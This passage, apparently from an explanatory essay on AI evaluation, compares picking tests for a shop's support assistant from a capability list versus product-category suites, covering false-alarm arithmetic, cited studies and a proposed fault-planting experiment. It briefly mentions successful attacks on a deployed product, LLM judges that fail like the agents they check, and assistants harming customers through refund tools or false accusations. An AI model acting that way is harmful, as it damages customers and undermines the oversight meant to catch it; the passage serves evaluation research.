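| Email courier companies | Ask for a complaint but give few facts | A judge looks for accusations the customer didn't make | None |

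Five of the eight tests appear in none of the sets, so a team that combined the sets for retrieval systems, chatbots and agents would still lack those five. In this example, relying on the categories alone is a bigger problem than choosing the wrong category.

The list would also produce fewer false alarms than eight ordinary metrics. Four of its tests use a judge, one uses a statistical test, and the other three use code. If the first five each have a 5% false-alarm rate and the code checks have almost none, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, the same as for five ordinary metrics. The team would also need to test whether the assistant does its job. Adding metrics for answer relevancy, conversation completeness and task completion would raise the chance to 34%. The team could limit false alarms by running the slower tests, such as the matched requests, only before major releases.

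The list changes with the product. If the shop stops the assistant from emailing courier companies, it can drop the last test, and if it lets the assistant phone them, it needs to add a new one. The label "agent" would stay the same in both cases.

The comparison somewhat favors the capability list, because the support assistant was invented to illustrate seven known kinds of harm. A real team wouldn't know the harms in advance. It might miss a customer who comes to depend on the assistant for company, since little in a list of documents and refund tools suggests that possibility. Gaikwad's warning that a search within a fixed list can't reveal what the list omits applies to these four questions too. Asking customers, couriers and support staff what they worry about would help, but it would take more time.

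### Evidence that these methods find more harm

None of these studies compares a method that starts from harms with a suite chosen by product category on the same system. Dejl and Pearson showed that some metrics track damage to a text much better than others. Ghosh and colleagues found many successful attacks on a working product, but they didn't run a standard retrieval or agent suite alongside their own. So we can't tell how many of those weaknesses the usual tests would have missed.

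The earlier experiments indirectly support some of the tests on the list. Setia and colleagues found that inspecting the final state revealed harms that a judge reading the trajectory had missed. That supports comparing databases, but a team could add the comparison to an ordinary agent suite without adopting a new method for choosing tests.

Some evidence also suggests that publishing a framework isn't enough. Developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) felt ill-equipped to assess the risks of agents, even though resources for this exist. They lacked a reliable standard for judging whether an agent's behavior was risky, and some of their safeguards, including LLM judges, could fail in the same ways as the agents. A capability list would give such a team things to test, but not a way to decide whether a particular late refund was unfair.

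Researchers could compare the two approaches directly. They could make several copies of one product, plant a different fault in some of them, such as a refund tool that deletes orders, and leave the others sound. Separate teams would then test the copies for the same number of hours, some choosing tests by product category and others using a list of capabilities. The researchers would count the faults each team found and the sound copies it wrongly failed. Whoever plants the faults shouldn't know the capability questions, or the experiment would have the same bias as the support assistant example.
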